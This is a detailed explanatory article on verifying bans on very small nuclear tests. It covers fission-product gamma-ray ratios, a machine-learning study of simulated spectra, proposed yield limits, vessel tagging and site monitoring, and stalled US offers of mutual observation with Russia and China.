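r_test = f × (Y / E) × (M / m)

Here f is the average number of atoms of the fission product that each fission leaves, Y/E is the number of fissions, m is the mass of plutonium-239 in the experiment, and M is the mass of one plutonium-239 atom.

A test with 1 kilogram of plutonium and a yield of 1 gram of TNT produces about 160 trillion fissions, or about one for every 16 billion plutonium atoms. The fission products are still measurable because they decay so much faster than plutonium. Zirconium-95, for example, has a half-life of 64 days, compared with 24,000 years for plutonium-239, so a zirconium-95 atom is almost 140,000 times as likely to decay on any given day.

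### Four things the inspectors may not know

Inspectors could calculate the yield from a single ratio if they knew every other quantity. But the host may not disclose the shielding, the date of the test, the mass of plutonium or the metal's history, and inspectors cannot always check what it does disclose.

Steel absorbs low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones. The 2026 study uses a plutonium line at 375 keV, while one of its most useful fission-product lines, from niobium-95, is at 766 keV. Based on standard absorption figures for iron, increasing the wall from 3 to 8 centimetres roughly triples the measured ratio of the niobium line to the plutonium line. An inspector who assumed a 3-centimetre wall when it was actually 8 centimetres thick would overestimate the yield about threefold.

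The date of the test matters because fission products decay. A weak niobium line could mean a small test last month or a larger one last year. Comparing several isotopes helps, because they decay at different rates and an old test leaves little of the short-lived ones relative to the long-lived ones. Satellite pictures of preparations at the site could also narrow the date.

The ratio gives fissions per atom of plutonium, so the inspectors also need the mass of plutonium to calculate the yield. A 1-gram yield from 150 grams of plutonium would produce the same ratio as a 20-gram yield from 3 kilograms.

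Finally, plutonium accumulates fission products before anyone compresses it. According to Jones and von Hippel, a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium undergoes about 28,000 spontaneous fissions a second. At that rate, it takes about four days on a shelf to reach 10 billion fissions, the number a planned American subcritical experiment would produce. The neutrons from these fissions also split other nuclei, and they split more in a solid ball than in a thin shell. The amount of most fission-product isotopes eventually levels off as decay balances production.

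Very small yields are therefore hard to measure this way, which could make inspections easier to accept. *Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2021), a conference paper, proposed using the fission products and activated steel to check the American accusation that Russia had conducted tests in the kilogram range. The paper pointed out that a permitted experiment releases less than a milligram, so inspectors might find nothing beyond the natural background and the effects of the host's own neutron and X-ray equipment. A host that had kept to the ban would reveal little about its experiment, but a kilogram-range test should leave a clear signal.

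### The first results with machine learning

The unknowns affect each line differently, so the pattern across many lines contains more information than any single ratio. Machine learning is a natural way to use that pattern. Researchers simulate many tests with known yields and train a program to relate the spectra to the yields.

De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests*, trained programs on thousands of simulated spectra like those a detector would record one month after a test. The best method told subcritical from supercritical tests with 97 percent accuracy. The researchers left it to later work to check whether this accuracy would hold under more varied conditions.

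That accuracy may be too low for regular use. If inspectors wrongly flagged 3 percent of permitted experiments in a country that conducted five a year, they would make a false accusation about once every seven years. The result also depends on which tests the researchers chose to simulate. A spectrum has no line that indicates the sign of α, so the program probably identified supercritical tests by their larger yields. It would be less accurate on a set with a larger share of strongly irradiated subcritical experiments and low-yield supercritical ones.

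By September 2025 the group had split the problem into two steps. In a poster at a CTBT conference in Vienna, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues described using machine learning to estimate the yield, then using the yield to narrow down the possible values of α. They had trained the program on millions of simulated spectra and showed its estimates for 1-gram and 1-kilogram tests six months after firing, with 6,000 spectra for each.

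### The 66 million spectra

For the 2026 study, the group simulated each test in three stages. They calculated which fission products had built up in the plutonium beforehand, then the chain reaction and its effects on the steel, and finally the gamma rays that would reach a germanium detector 20 centimetres outside the vessel. They varied six quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
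| Yield (TNT equivalent) | 0.1 milligrams to 1 ton | 1,000 |
| Time since the test | 30 to 365 days | 11 |
| Thickness of the vessel | 3 to 8 centimetres | 6 |
| Mass of plutonium | 0.15 to 3 kilograms | 10 |
| Shape before the test | solid ball or shell | 2 |
| Length of the measurement | 1.5 to 24 hours | 5 |

These values make 6.6 million combinations. For each one, the group created ten spectra with different random variation in the gamma-ray counts, for a total of 66 million. The combinations cover 1.32 million different physical situations, ignoring differences in the length of the measurement, which the inspectors would choose.

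From each spectrum they calculated 82 ratios between a fission-product line and the plutonium line. If a fission-product line was too weak to detect, they set its ratio to zero. If the plutonium line was too weak, they discarded the spectrum.

They compared six machine-learning methods and got the best results with XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts spectra using tests such as whether the niobium ratio is above a certain value, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For a limit of 1 gram, XGBoost scored 0.996 and a neural network 0.903 on a measure that counts both false alarms and missed violations, where 1 is perfect. Both scores are inflated because most of the simulated yields were far from the limit and therefore easier to classify.

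The group then made the problem harder by using only yields within a factor of ten of the limit. For limits from 1 gram to 100 kilograms, every measure of performance stayed above 0.96. With a limit of 1 kilogram, accuracy was over 95 percent even for yields 100 grams above or below it.

Almost all the errors were in tests with yields close to the limit, and their consequences depend on which side of the limit the yield fell. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the program missed 2 percent of tests with a yield of 13 kilograms, but it wrongly flagged 13 percent of those with a yield of 9 kilograms. A host would therefore want to stay well below any agreed limit, or to have inspectors raise an alarm only for yields some distance above it.

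A second program estimated the yield itself. Its average error was 12.4 percent, and about four fifths of its estimates were between 16.5 percent too low and 19.7 percent too high. CORRTEX, the cable method of 1988, was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But the Americans and Soviets tried CORRTEX on real explosions, while the group tested its program only on simulated ones.

### Where the method fails

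The method works best between about 100 grams and 1 kilogram. Around 1 gram, there are fewer fission products, and the weaker lines disappear into the background. A thick vessel or a long delay makes this worse. At a 1-gram limit, the program made more errors with spectra taken a year after the test than with those taken after a month. Counting for longer and knowing the date of the test both help.

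The group's detailed results begin at a yield of 1 gram, although it also simulated smaller yields. One gram is about ten thousand times the 0.1 milligrams that the group gives as typical for a subcritical experiment. The method can therefore catch tests that are much too large, but the published results do not show that it can measure a permitted experiment.

Large yields cause the opposite problem, because gamma rays from the fission products drown out the plutonium line. The group discarded the spectra where this happened, and the quoted accuracy excludes them. In its analysis of high yield limits, it discarded 25 percent of the cases with 0.15 kilograms of plutonium, but only 2.6 percent of those with 3 kilograms. Inspectors who obtained an unusable spectrum might have to return some months later, when the fission products had decayed. For yield limits of around 10 kilograms and above,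 spectra taken after a year gave fewer errors than those taken after a month.

When the group trained the program on a narrow range of yields and tested it on a wide one, its estimates were also badly wrong for yields outside the training range. A vessel wall 12 centimetres thick could cause similar errors, since the training data stop at 8 centimetres. The group therefore recommends training on broad ranges.

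Estimates at high yields improved when the program also received the mass of plutonium, but a wrong figure from the host would make them worse than no figure. A host could exploit this by giving a false mass. It could also put extra plutonium in the vessel, away from the explosive, which would lower every ratio. The simulations did not include deliberate deception of this kind.

Some of the physical assumptions are also uncertain. The group spread the debris evenly over the inner wall, though it found that other arrangements made little difference. It used the thickness of the steel to represent all the shielding, but a real vessel also contains broken instruments and supports. It also assumed that the fission products in the plutonium had levelled off within a year before the test. That holds well for niobium-95, which has a half-life of about 35 days, but not for caesium-137, which has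 a half-life of 30 years and one of the most useful lines. The error matters little for a kilogram-range test, which produces far more caesium than the plutonium would have accumulated, but it could matter near a gram.

The most serious limitation is that the same simulation produced both the training data and the test data. If the simulation is wrong about how plutonium coats a steel wall, for example, the program learns the mistake and still gets a high score. No spectra from real very small tests are available, and the group doesn't expect any soon. Laboratories could try a partial check without revealing anything about weapons. They could irradiate a plutonium sample in a reactor until it had undergone a known number of fissions, seal it in a steel vessel and use the program to estimate the yield.

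### The same yield from a permitted and a banned experiment

Even a perfect yield estimate would not always settle whether an experiment complied with the zero-yield standard, because the standard concerns the sign of α and the debris shows only how many fissions took place.

Suppose two experiments each release the fission energy of 1 gram of TNT, about 160 trillion fissions. In the permitted experiment, α is −0.01 per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) throughout. The outer integral in the yield equation is then 1/0.01, or 100 nanoseconds. To produce 160 trillion fissions, the starting neutrons must cause 1.6 trillion fissions per nanosecond.

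In the banned one, α is +0.01 per nanosecond for 300 nanoseconds and −0.01 after that. The reaction grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, before it fades. Growth adds about 1,910 nanoseconds to the integral and fading adds about 2,010, a total of about 3,920. A starting rate of 41 billion fissions per nanosecond is now enough.

| | Permitted experiment | Banned experiment |
|---|---|---|
| α, per nanosecond | −0.01 throughout | +0.01 for 300 nanoseconds, then −0.01 |
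| Starting rate, fissions per nanosecond | 1.6 trillion | 41 billion |
| Value of the integral | 100 nanoseconds | about 3,920 nanoseconds |
| Total fissions | 160 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Yield (TNT equivalent) | 1 gram | 1 gram |

In a real implosion α changes smoothly, but the result would be similar. The banned experiment starts with a burst about 40 times weaker, but the reaction grows enough to make up the difference. If both experiments use the same mass of plutonium in the same kind of vessel, their fission products have the same ratios to plutonium a month later, and no program could tell the spectra apart.

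Inspectors could tell a subcritical experiment from a supercritical one if they knew the strength of the neutron source. Under the 1997 assumption of 100 generations, a subcritical reaction could produce at most about 100 fissions for each starting fission. If the debris shows more, the reaction must have been supercritical at some point.

This test works well for kilogram yields. *High-Fidelity Dynamic Neutron Imaging and Radiography for Subcritical Experiments and Other Applications*, a technical report from the Nevada site, describes a source that gave about 800 billion neutrons in a pulse of roughly 100 nanoseconds. Even if every neutron caused a fission, a subcritical reaction could produce at most 80 trillion fissions, equivalent to half a gram of TNT. A 1-kilogram yield would need 200,000 fissions for each neutron, which only a growing reaction could produce.

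A 1-gram yield would suggest a supercritical test with that source, but a stronger source could produce the same yield in a subcritical test. The fusion experiments that Jones and von Hippel considered could release 10 trillion neutrons inside the plutonium, which raises the maximum subcritical yield to about 6 grams. Based on their earlier work, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues put the general limit higher, at a few tens of grams. Above that, they regard a test as unambiguously supercritical whatever the source. Below it, inspectors would need to examine the neutron source or have measured the prompt gamma rays, which show directly whether the reaction grew.

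### Replacing zero with a small limit

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest in the 2026 study that if yield is easier to verify than criticality, governments could agree to limit yield instead. They argue that an arms control rule should serve the treaty's purpose and let inspectors reach a conclusion that all sides trust, and that the zero-yield standard arguably does neither. They are fairly confident that a limit of about 1 gram of TNT would make tests useless for developing new warheads, at least for countries with limited knowledge of weapon science. They are less sure that it would restrain the established nuclear powers. A limit in the milligram range might restrain them better but be harder to verify.

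Governments considered such limits during the CTBT negotiations, before settling on a zero-yield standard. The United States proposed 1.8 kilograms and Britain 45 kilograms. The American limit was also the top of the range that the US government used to define hydronuclear tests, so it would have allowed all of them. A 1-gram limit would be 1,800 times stricter than the American one.

But it would make some supercritical tests legal. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues noted in their 2023 article. Governments that have held to that position for decades would have to explain why a small enough nuclear explosion is now acceptable. Countries without nuclear weapons, which accepted the treaty as a complete ban, could see this as a concession to the countries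 that have them. Any government could also ask to raise a numerical limit once it was set.

The group's historical examples do not resolve this objection. One is the 1974 treaty that capped weapon tests at 150 kilotons but did not cover explosions for civil engineering, a gap that a second treaty closed two years later. The other is the 1997 agreement that gave nuclear inspectors more access after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In both cases governments extended the rules to activities that the rules had missed, whereas a yield limit would relax the American standard for the smallest tests to make compliance easier to check.

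Relaxing it would probably do little military harm. The 2012 American review found no significant advantage even in tests below one ton, which is a million times the proposed limit. A 1-gram test would still produce about 16,000 times as many fissions as a planned American subcritical experiment, so cheap instruments would receive a much stronger signal. Russia and China might welcome that, but American officials might not, because their government is paying for costly instruments so that it can do without such tests.

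Governments could get most of the benefit by keeping the treaty's zero-yield standard and agreeing to treat a yield above, say, 50 grams as proof of a violation. A smaller yield would not prove either a violation or compliance. Some slightly supercritical tests would go undetected, as they do now, but inspectors could catch the kilogram-range tests that the United States says it is worried about. This seems a better use of the method than a new legal limit, because no government would have to approve of small nuclear explosions.

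### Why a yes or no reveals less

Whichever limit governments chose, inspectors would only need to know whether the yield was above it. They could learn more from the exact yield than the host wants to reveal. In a planned American experiment, for example, they could divide the 10 billion fissions in the debris by the 500 million that the neutron source started, which gives an average chain of 20 fissions. That implies a k of 0.95, which is a clue to how far the plutonium compressed. Inspectors need to know the strength of the source to judge a borderline case, so the host has to protect the exact yield. If inspectors were told only that the yield was below the limit, they could calculate a maximum for the average chain but not its actual length.

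Warhead inspections involve the same conflict. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, write that after several decades of research no technology had both confirmed that a warhead was real and kept its design secret. One traditional compromise is to sort the gamma rays into a few broad energy bands, which hides the detail. In a talk summarised in the German Physical Society's conference programme *Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (DPG, 2024), Fichtlscherer and Kütt said that such systems are easy to deceive and often fail to distinguish similar objects.

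A full spectrum from a vessel would also be revealing, since it contains information about the plutonium's composition as well as the yield. The host could insist on a sealed instrument, like the box suggested for prompt gamma rays, that runs the program and displays only "above" or "below".

The 2026 results suggest that the instrument could be fairly simple. With only eight of the 82 lines, the group's program was about as accurate as before for limits of 1, 10 and 100 grams, but less accurate for higher limits. The instrument could use only those eight lines and the plutonium line, and ignore the rest of the spectrum. One of the eight is at 511 keV, the energy of the gamma rays produced when a positron, the antimatter counterpart of an electron, meets an electron. This line is useful because many fission products contribute to it, but any other source of positrons in the vessel would contribute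 too, so the two sides would have to agree on what else could go inside.

They would also have to fix the limit in advance. If inspectors could choose a new limit for each measurement, they could start at 1 kilogram, then try 100 grams or 10 kilograms depending on the answer, and soon have a good estimate of the yield. With one fixed limit, repeating the measurement would tell them almost nothing new.

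The group has released its simulation code and all 13.2 million spectra for 24-hour measurements, so the host would not have to trust a program that its rivals had trained. Each side could train its own version and compare the results on the same simulated vessels before they agreed on which version to seal inside the instrument.

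## Accounting for every vessel and tunnel

Even a perfect instrument can measure only the vessels the host presents. A state could let inspectors examine five harmless vessels a year and fire a sixth experiment in a tunnel they never saw. To catch that, inspectors would need their own count of vessels and explosions. They would also need continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken assurance that an inspected object is the one the host declared and that nobody has altered or swapped it.

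In their 2023 article, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues outlined how inspectors could account for every vessel and tunnel. Inspectors would monitor the shafts and tunnels that lead into the underground laboratory, mark each vessel so that they could recognise it later, and install seismic stations on the site. The host would agree not to bury a vessel until the inspectors had examined it. Lewis had already proposed limiting subcritical experiments to one place in each country, a rule that would make all of this easier.

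### One laboratory in each country

Lewis proposes that the United States and Russia sign a supplementary agreement confining subcritical experiments to two dedicated facilities, PULSE in Nevada and one on Novaya Zemlya. Lewis thinks the new tunnel complex on Novaya Zemlya, at an entrance called A-8, may be the Russian equivalent of PULSE.

Lewis's rule would simplify arguments about experiments elsewhere on the sites. At present, an American analyst who sees a vessel entering another Russian tunnel cannot call it a violation without knowing whether the chain reaction grew. Under the rule, exploding plutonium in that tunnel would be a violation even if k stayed well below 1, though the analyst would still need evidence that the vessel contained plutonium.

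Inspectors would also have fewer entrances to monitor. Chalmers and Wingo cite satellite analysis showing that Russia, China and the United States each maintain several tunnels that may be available for future tests.

Russia would have to confirm where its laboratory is, which outsiders have only inferred from satellite pictures. Lewis's 2018 proposal leaves out China, which has since become the target of the most specific American accusations. China would also have to name a facility.

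Lewis preferred a two-country agreement because the CTBT cannot single out particular members for extra monitoring. The two governments would also not have to share technical details with every other party. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the full text of the American review that doubted the value of very small tests, warns that some details that established nuclear powers can safely share with each other might help other countries build weapons.

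De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest instead that inspectors from the treaty organisation could run most of the system remotely. The two ideas are compatible. The organisation could watch the entrances and check the markings, which would reveal little about weapon design, while the rival governments examined the vessels.

### Recognising a vessel

Vessels of the same model look alike, so a host that had conducted a banned test in one could show visitors a different one. Tolk warned in a 1992 Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, that swapping identical parts is one of the easiest ways to defeat security equipment.

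A serial number would not help much. Printed codes are easy to counterfeit, according to Fraunhofer IFAM's *Markerless and robust component identification*. Tolk's colleague Don Bauder argued that an adversary with the right technology can copy any designed pattern, as forgers in Hong Kong had done with the holograms on credit cards. Flat patterns and surface features can be copied too, but a pattern with depth that forms at random is the hardest to copy.

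Sandia made such a pattern to identify nuclear missiles under arms control treaties. Technicians mix flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron mineral, into a clear adhesive and paint the mixture onto the object. Under a lamp, some flakes glint, and a photograph of them looks like a starry sky. Different flakes glint when the lamp moves, so a forger would have to put thousands of flakes in the right places and at the right angles.

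To check the tag later, inspectors return the camera to within about a millimetre of its original position and photograph the tag under the same lights. A computer then subtracts the old image from the new one. If the tag is genuine, very little is left. The adhesive should break into small pieces if anyone tries to peel the tag off and move it to another vessel.

Tolk's equipment worked from about −29 to 52 degrees Celsius, which matters on an Arctic island. In *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues adapted the idea for objects with complicated shapes, using a reader that does not touch them. Both features would suit a curved, radioactive vessel. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, by the same group, describes the current tags as robust and low-cost.

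However, a containment vessel has to hold an explosion, whereas a missile normally sits unfired. If the shock cracked a tag's adhesive, the damage could look like tampering. Inspectors could therefore also record a "fingerprint" of the steel itself. Fraunhofer IFAM identifies parts by their surface microstructure, though by Bauder's rule a determined state might copy that. Tolk considered a random pattern inside the wall material almost impossible to transfer. Engineers have used eddy currents to image the internal structure of metal parts and recognise them even after bending or coating them, so this kind of fingerprint might survive a firing better than a glued tag.

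### Monitoring the entrances and the ground

Inspectors can easily spot a six-foot steel vessel with a camera at a tunnel entrance. Plutonium is easier to hide because the 7.5-kilogram ball that Jones and von Hippel modelled is less than 10 centimetres across. But spontaneous fission in the ball releases more than 400,000 neutrons a second, so inspectors could put neutron detectors beside the camera.

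The host could shield the plutonium, but one of the shields considered in 1997, half a metre of lithium hydride, would make the crate over a metre wide. Inspectors could insist on looking inside any closed container of that size.

Seismic stations on the site would give inspectors a separate count of explosions. According to the National Research Council, the NNSA has tried this at a subcritical experiment that used a few kilograms of explosive. Seismometers about a kilometre away detected it easily. With several stations, inspectors could also locate an explosion by comparing when the waves reached each one. If the waves travelled at 4 kilometres a second, a timing error of a thousandth of a second would correspond to only about 4 metres of distance.

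Counting vessels would miss a test that used none, such as one in a sealed alcove like those of the early American experiments, but monitoring ground shaking would catch it. The host would have to declare its other explosions, such as construction blasts and the chemical explosion in P Tunnel in September 2026, so that inspectors could exclude them.

In the same trial, the NNSA put radiation sensors near the experiment to confirm that no radioactive gas, such as xenon, escaped. Finding no xenon is weak evidence when the vessel is well sealed. The NNSA still concluded that xenon detectors would be effective for monitoring a test site, along with seismic and acoustic sensors and video. The xenon detectors would be most useful for detecting a larger test or a leaking vessel.

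### One vessel from arrival to release

When an empty vessel reached the site, inspectors would tag it, record its fingerprint and measure its wall thickness, which they would need later to interpret the gamma rays. They would also check the steel for radioactivity from earlier use. To keep a vessel out of the records, the host would have to get it into the laboratory unseen.

The host's crew would then load the plutonium and explosive in private, since the design of the device is secret. Inspectors would only read the tag and count neutrons as the loaded vessel passed through the entrance, and could not tell at this stage whether the device would stay subcritical. The neutron count would make it harder for the host to add spare plutonium to disguise the yield, but it would also give inspectors a rough idea of how much the experiment used. A host that wanted to keep the amount secret might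 allow only an alarm that sounds when the count exceeds an agreed maximum.

A cheater would have to get a second device past both the camera and the neutron detectors, or dig another way in. Satellites might photograph the rubble from digging, and the seismic stations might record the vibrations. The host could also feed an old recording into the camera's cable, so the equipment would need to mark its data in a way the host could not imitate.

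The host would announce the firing, and the seismic stations would record its time and place. A cheater might fire a banned test nearby at the same instant, so that the two looked like a single explosion. If the host had declared the amount of explosive, the combined signal might be suspiciously strong. The cheater would still have had to bring extra plutonium through the entrance.

Under current practice, the host would then bury the vessel and most of the evidence with it. The new rule would require the host to keep the vessel in a monitored room until inspectors came. They could wait months, because the gamma rays would still be measurable. If they visited once a year, a country conducting three to five experiments a year would need space for no more than about five vessels. Visiting twice a year would make yields near one gram easier to detect.

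The waiting period would be the best time to swap the vessel for a clean one. A cheating host would need a spare vessel of the same model, copies of the tag and the fingerprint, and a way past the camera. The spare would also have to contain plutonium debris, or the gamma rays would reveal the swap. The host could produce that debris by firing a permitted experiment inside the spare, but the seismic stations would record that explosion too.

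At the inspection, the team would check the tag and fingerprint and then measure the gamma rays, which would show whether the yield was above the agreed limit. It might also take some tags at random to its own laboratory. Tolk thought the threat of laboratory analysis would deter most forgery.

Once the vessel had passed, the inspectors would close its entry in the records, and the host could bury the vessel. If the host wanted to reuse it, the inspectors would keep the gamma-ray reading so they would not mistake the old fission products for new ones.

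A rule for new vessels would not settle the accusations about past Russian tests, because it would not cover vessels already buried. Russia could agree to dig some of them up, and this may be feasible. Chalmers and Wingo report that crews cleaning up the old Soviet site at Semipalatinsk handled and moved containment vessels from nuclear tests. But inspectors would have no record showing that an old vessel was the one used in a disputed test.

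### What the host would object to

The host would worry most about its secrets. A camera at the entrance would show how often the laboratory worked and what large equipment it used. Seismic stations would show roughly how much explosive went into each experiment. Remote monitoring would keep foreign inspectors off the site most of the time, but it would send a constant flow of data to people the host did not control. The host might find the gamma-ray measurement easier to accept because, as de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues argued in 2021, the vessel from a permitted experiment should reveal little.

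Test sites also contain secret work unrelated to nuclear testing. Chalmers and Wingo note that other military activities take place near both Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur. The CTBT's inspection rules allow a host country to restrict access to areas of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, although inspectors may look in from the boundary. The same rules could protect secret buildings near a subcritical laboratory. But a tunnel would fit inside 4 square kilometres, so the seismic stations would have to cover the restricted areas too.

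The United States would also need Britain's consent to inspections in Nevada. Britain conducts its own subcritical experiments there and shares containment vessels with the Americans, so inspectors would be examining British experiments too.

Governments have objected to the cost of similar monitoring before. During the CTBT negotiations, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden were among the countries that wanted to ban preparations for nuclear tests as well as the tests. France, Russia and the United States replied that a ban on preparations would be too difficult and costly to verify. Monitoring one declared laboratory is a much smaller job than looking for preparations anywhere in a country. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues did not estimate the cost in 2023, but cameras, tags and seismometers should be cheap compared with the $3.3 billion that the United States is spending on new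 equipment and tunnels at PULSE. Delays might cost more than the monitoring equipment, for example if a broken camera stopped a crew from firing.

Governments would have to weigh this burden against the danger of doing nothing. After touring the Nevada tunnels, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024 that many experts fear accusations over very small tests could lead to a return to full-scale ones. Officials who do not share that fear, or who would welcome full-scale testing, are unlikely to accept even monitoring that adds little burden.

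### Experiments away from the declared site

A state could also avoid the system by running banned tests somewhere else. China's 1993 hydronuclear experiment, for example, took place at an institute in Sichuan, far from Lop Nur. A weapons institute may already have the explosives, vessels and trained staff, so the cheating state would not have to build a second PULSE.

Distant sensors would almost certainly miss such a small test, and even if the CTBT were in force, inspectors would need to know where to look. The remaining ways to find one are satellites, intercepted messages and informants.

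De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2026 study. They cite the 1997 agreement, prompted by Iraq's secret nuclear programme, that extended inspectors' access from declared facilities to undeclared sites. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspections chiefly concern countries without nuclear weapons. To close the same gap for subcritical experiments, the United States, Russia and China would have to let inspectors into their weapon laboratories.

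## The offers of mutual observation and why they stalled

No government appears to have let a rival measure a subcritical experiment, let alone inspect its weapon laboratories. In 1996, American physicists asked the US government to share evidence about its own experiments. The United States offered Russia and China mutual measurements in 2023, and neither had answered four months later. In October 2026, CNN reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, which China denied within three days.

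### The first request

In late 1996, before the first American subcritical experiment, von Hippel and Jones asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for an independent panel to review the need for each experiment and a study of whether the laboratories could do the work above ground. If any experiments went ahead, they also wanted enough openness to convince other countries that the chain reaction stayed subcritical.

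Jones and von Hippel described the Energy Department's answers the following year. The department considered the first request already met, because JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had reviewed the need for the experiments. It agreed to support a JASON study of above-ground alternatives, which was the second request. American advisers could deal with both of these. But the department had not agreed to the third request, which was to give other countries physical data on whether the experiments were subcritical.

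The two physicists suggested that an international organisation could take the radiation measurements. They also credited Li Bin, a researcher at an applied physics institute in Beijing, with prompting them to take up the question. At least one Chinese scientist was therefore discussing the problem with Americans from the start, although his government's view cannot be inferred from this.

The United States also had reasons to want such data from Russia. In March 1996 the Washington Times published leaks about activity at Novaya Zemlya two months earlier. One official told the newspaper that many people in the Pentagon believed Russia had set off a small nuclear weapon, but a State Department spokesman said the Russian moratorium was continuing. Regular measurements at Russian experiments might have helped settle such arguments inside the US government, but Washington could hardly ask for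 them while it withheld measurements from its own experiments.

### Russian and Chinese conditions

In November 2001 Russia reportedly suggested extra measures at the test sites, to begin once the CTBT was in force. The US Senate had voted against ratification two years earlier, so that condition could not be met for the time being. Still, the suggestion implies that Russia did not object in principle to measures beyond the treaty's inspections.

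By 2020 Russia had become firmer. Von Hippel wrote that Russia refused access to Novaya Zemlya until the United States ratified the treaty, as Russia had done. This was a reasonable bargaining position. Once the treaty is in force, any party can request an inspection in Nevada or at Novaya Zemlya. If Russia opened its site beforehand, the United States would get some of the treaty's benefits without its obligations.

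The position has been harder to defend since November 2023, when Russia withdrew its own ratification. According to Kommersant, Russian officials still say the treaty is not in force because Washington does not want international restrictions.

China wanted the United States to go first. Von Hippel traced this attitude to the Energy Department's veto of a Chinese visit to Nevada. Going first could mean opening the American test site or ratifying the treaty. In 2023 de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues thought China was most likely waiting for ratification. They expected most Republican senators to oppose ratification again unless the White House backed a major campaign to persuade them.

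American officials could say that they had already opened their test site, if that was all China wanted. *Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein* (2023) lists several examples. In May 2016 the NNSA let the treaty organisation train inspectors at the Nevada site, with participants from 32 countries. That October it brought the organisation's head and a group of diplomats there. The weapon laboratories also published photographs and descriptions of their subcritical experiments. None of this gave Chinese scientists any measurements or made up for the visit that the Energy Department had vetoed.

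American openness also depended on who was in office. Von Hippel wrote in 2020 that the Trump administration was not encouraging the laboratories to discuss transparency at the test site. A group of senators was urging the president to withdraw the American signature from the treaty so the country could resume nuclear explosions.

### The offer of June 2023

On 19 June 2023 Jill Hruby, the NNSA's administrator, put forward four ideas in a speech at a conference of the treaty organisation in Vienna (Hruby 2023, *The CTBT*). She was more definite about some than others.

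| Measure | How far Hruby committed the NNSA | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| International observers, for research on monitoring subcritical experiments | "open to hosting" them | When the experiment took place, and how well monitoring methods work |
| Radiation detectors at each other's experiments | "open to working with others to develop a regime" | Whether the radiation was consistent with a subcritical experiment |
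| Live or recorded video | "exploring the possibility" | That an explosion took place, but nothing about the chain reaction |
| Observers in a control room or similar place | A long-term intention | That nobody had tampered with the detectors' containers |

The second idea was the most important, because it would have tested the claim that an experiment was subcritical. The fourth would have supported the second, because visitors have to leave the underground room before the explosion, and from a control room they could help keep an unbroken record of who had handled the detectors' containers.

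Hruby added that the NNSA had "many technical ideas" about how mutual measurements could work, but she did not describe them. She said she looked forward to working with Russia and China on bilateral or trilateral confidence-building measures. She did not suggest a date, a number of visitors or a first meeting, or name the Russian and Chinese sites that Americans would want to see.

The NNSA already practised this kind of openness with explosions that used no plutonium. Hruby said it had hosted foreign observers at underground chemical explosions. It also notified the treaty organisation and regional seismic networks, and published the data. Hinderstein said the next day that the NNSA gave advance notice of large explosions so that monitoring stations would be working. It could have done the same for subcritical experiments without waiting for Russia or China to agree. Instead, it publicly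 announced its next subcritical experiment, in May 2024, two days after conducting it.

Hruby's offer to host foreign observers did not require Russia or China to host any in return. The NNSA could have invited some to the May 2024 experiment, but it does not appear to have done so. This was a missed opportunity, because that is the only subcritical experiment the United States has announced since the speech.

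Other parts of the two speeches may have worried the countries the Americans were trying to reassure. Hruby called subcritical experiments in Nevada the most important way the United States stays ready to resume nuclear testing. Hinderstein mentioned a standing presidential instruction to maintain that readiness, which she called an uncomfortable subject. Both said the United States had no plans to test, but a Russian official could still conclude that the laboratory offered for inspection was also keeping crews and equipment ready for a full nuclear explosion. A radiation detector could show that one experiment was subcritical, but it could not address that worry.

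### Four months without a reply

Arms control groups quickly supported the idea. Reaching Critical Will's *Civil society statement to the 13th Article XIV Conference*, prepared for a 2023 meeting on bringing the treaty into force, urged countries with active test sites to join the technical discussions Hruby had proposed.

By mid-October 2023 neither Russia nor China had responded to the US proposal, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues. The United States did not appear to have published the details or sent a written version. The researchers were not surprised by the silence, given the lack of a formal proposal and the tensions over Ukraine and with China.

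Meanwhile, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, visited Novaya Zemlya in August, and in October the parliament began to withdraw Russia's ratification. These events gave the NNSA little reason to expect a favourable answer, though they may not have been reactions to Hruby's speech.

Because Hruby had made the offer in a speech, the Russian and Chinese governments could ignore it without consequence. A formal note naming a time and place would have been harder to ignore. Even a refusal would have helped the United States learn whether they objected to the detectors, the access or the whole idea. Neither government appears to have answered publicly since.

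In July 2024 China also ended related talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

### President Trump's instruction to test

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States would "immediately" begin testing nuclear weapons (Wang 2025, *Trump orders nuclear weapons testing ahead of high-stakes meeting with Xi*). He said the testing would be "on an equal basis" with other countries.

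Energy Secretary Chris Wright then tried to narrow the instruction. In an interview quoted by Exchange Monitor (2025), he said the plan was for "systems tests" using "noncritical explosions", which would check that the other parts of a weapon produced the right geometry. He said people in Nevada need not worry about seeing a mushroom cloud. Exchange Monitor took him to mean subcritical experiments, but "noncritical" is not a standard term, and his description would also fit a hydrodynamic experiment without plutonium.

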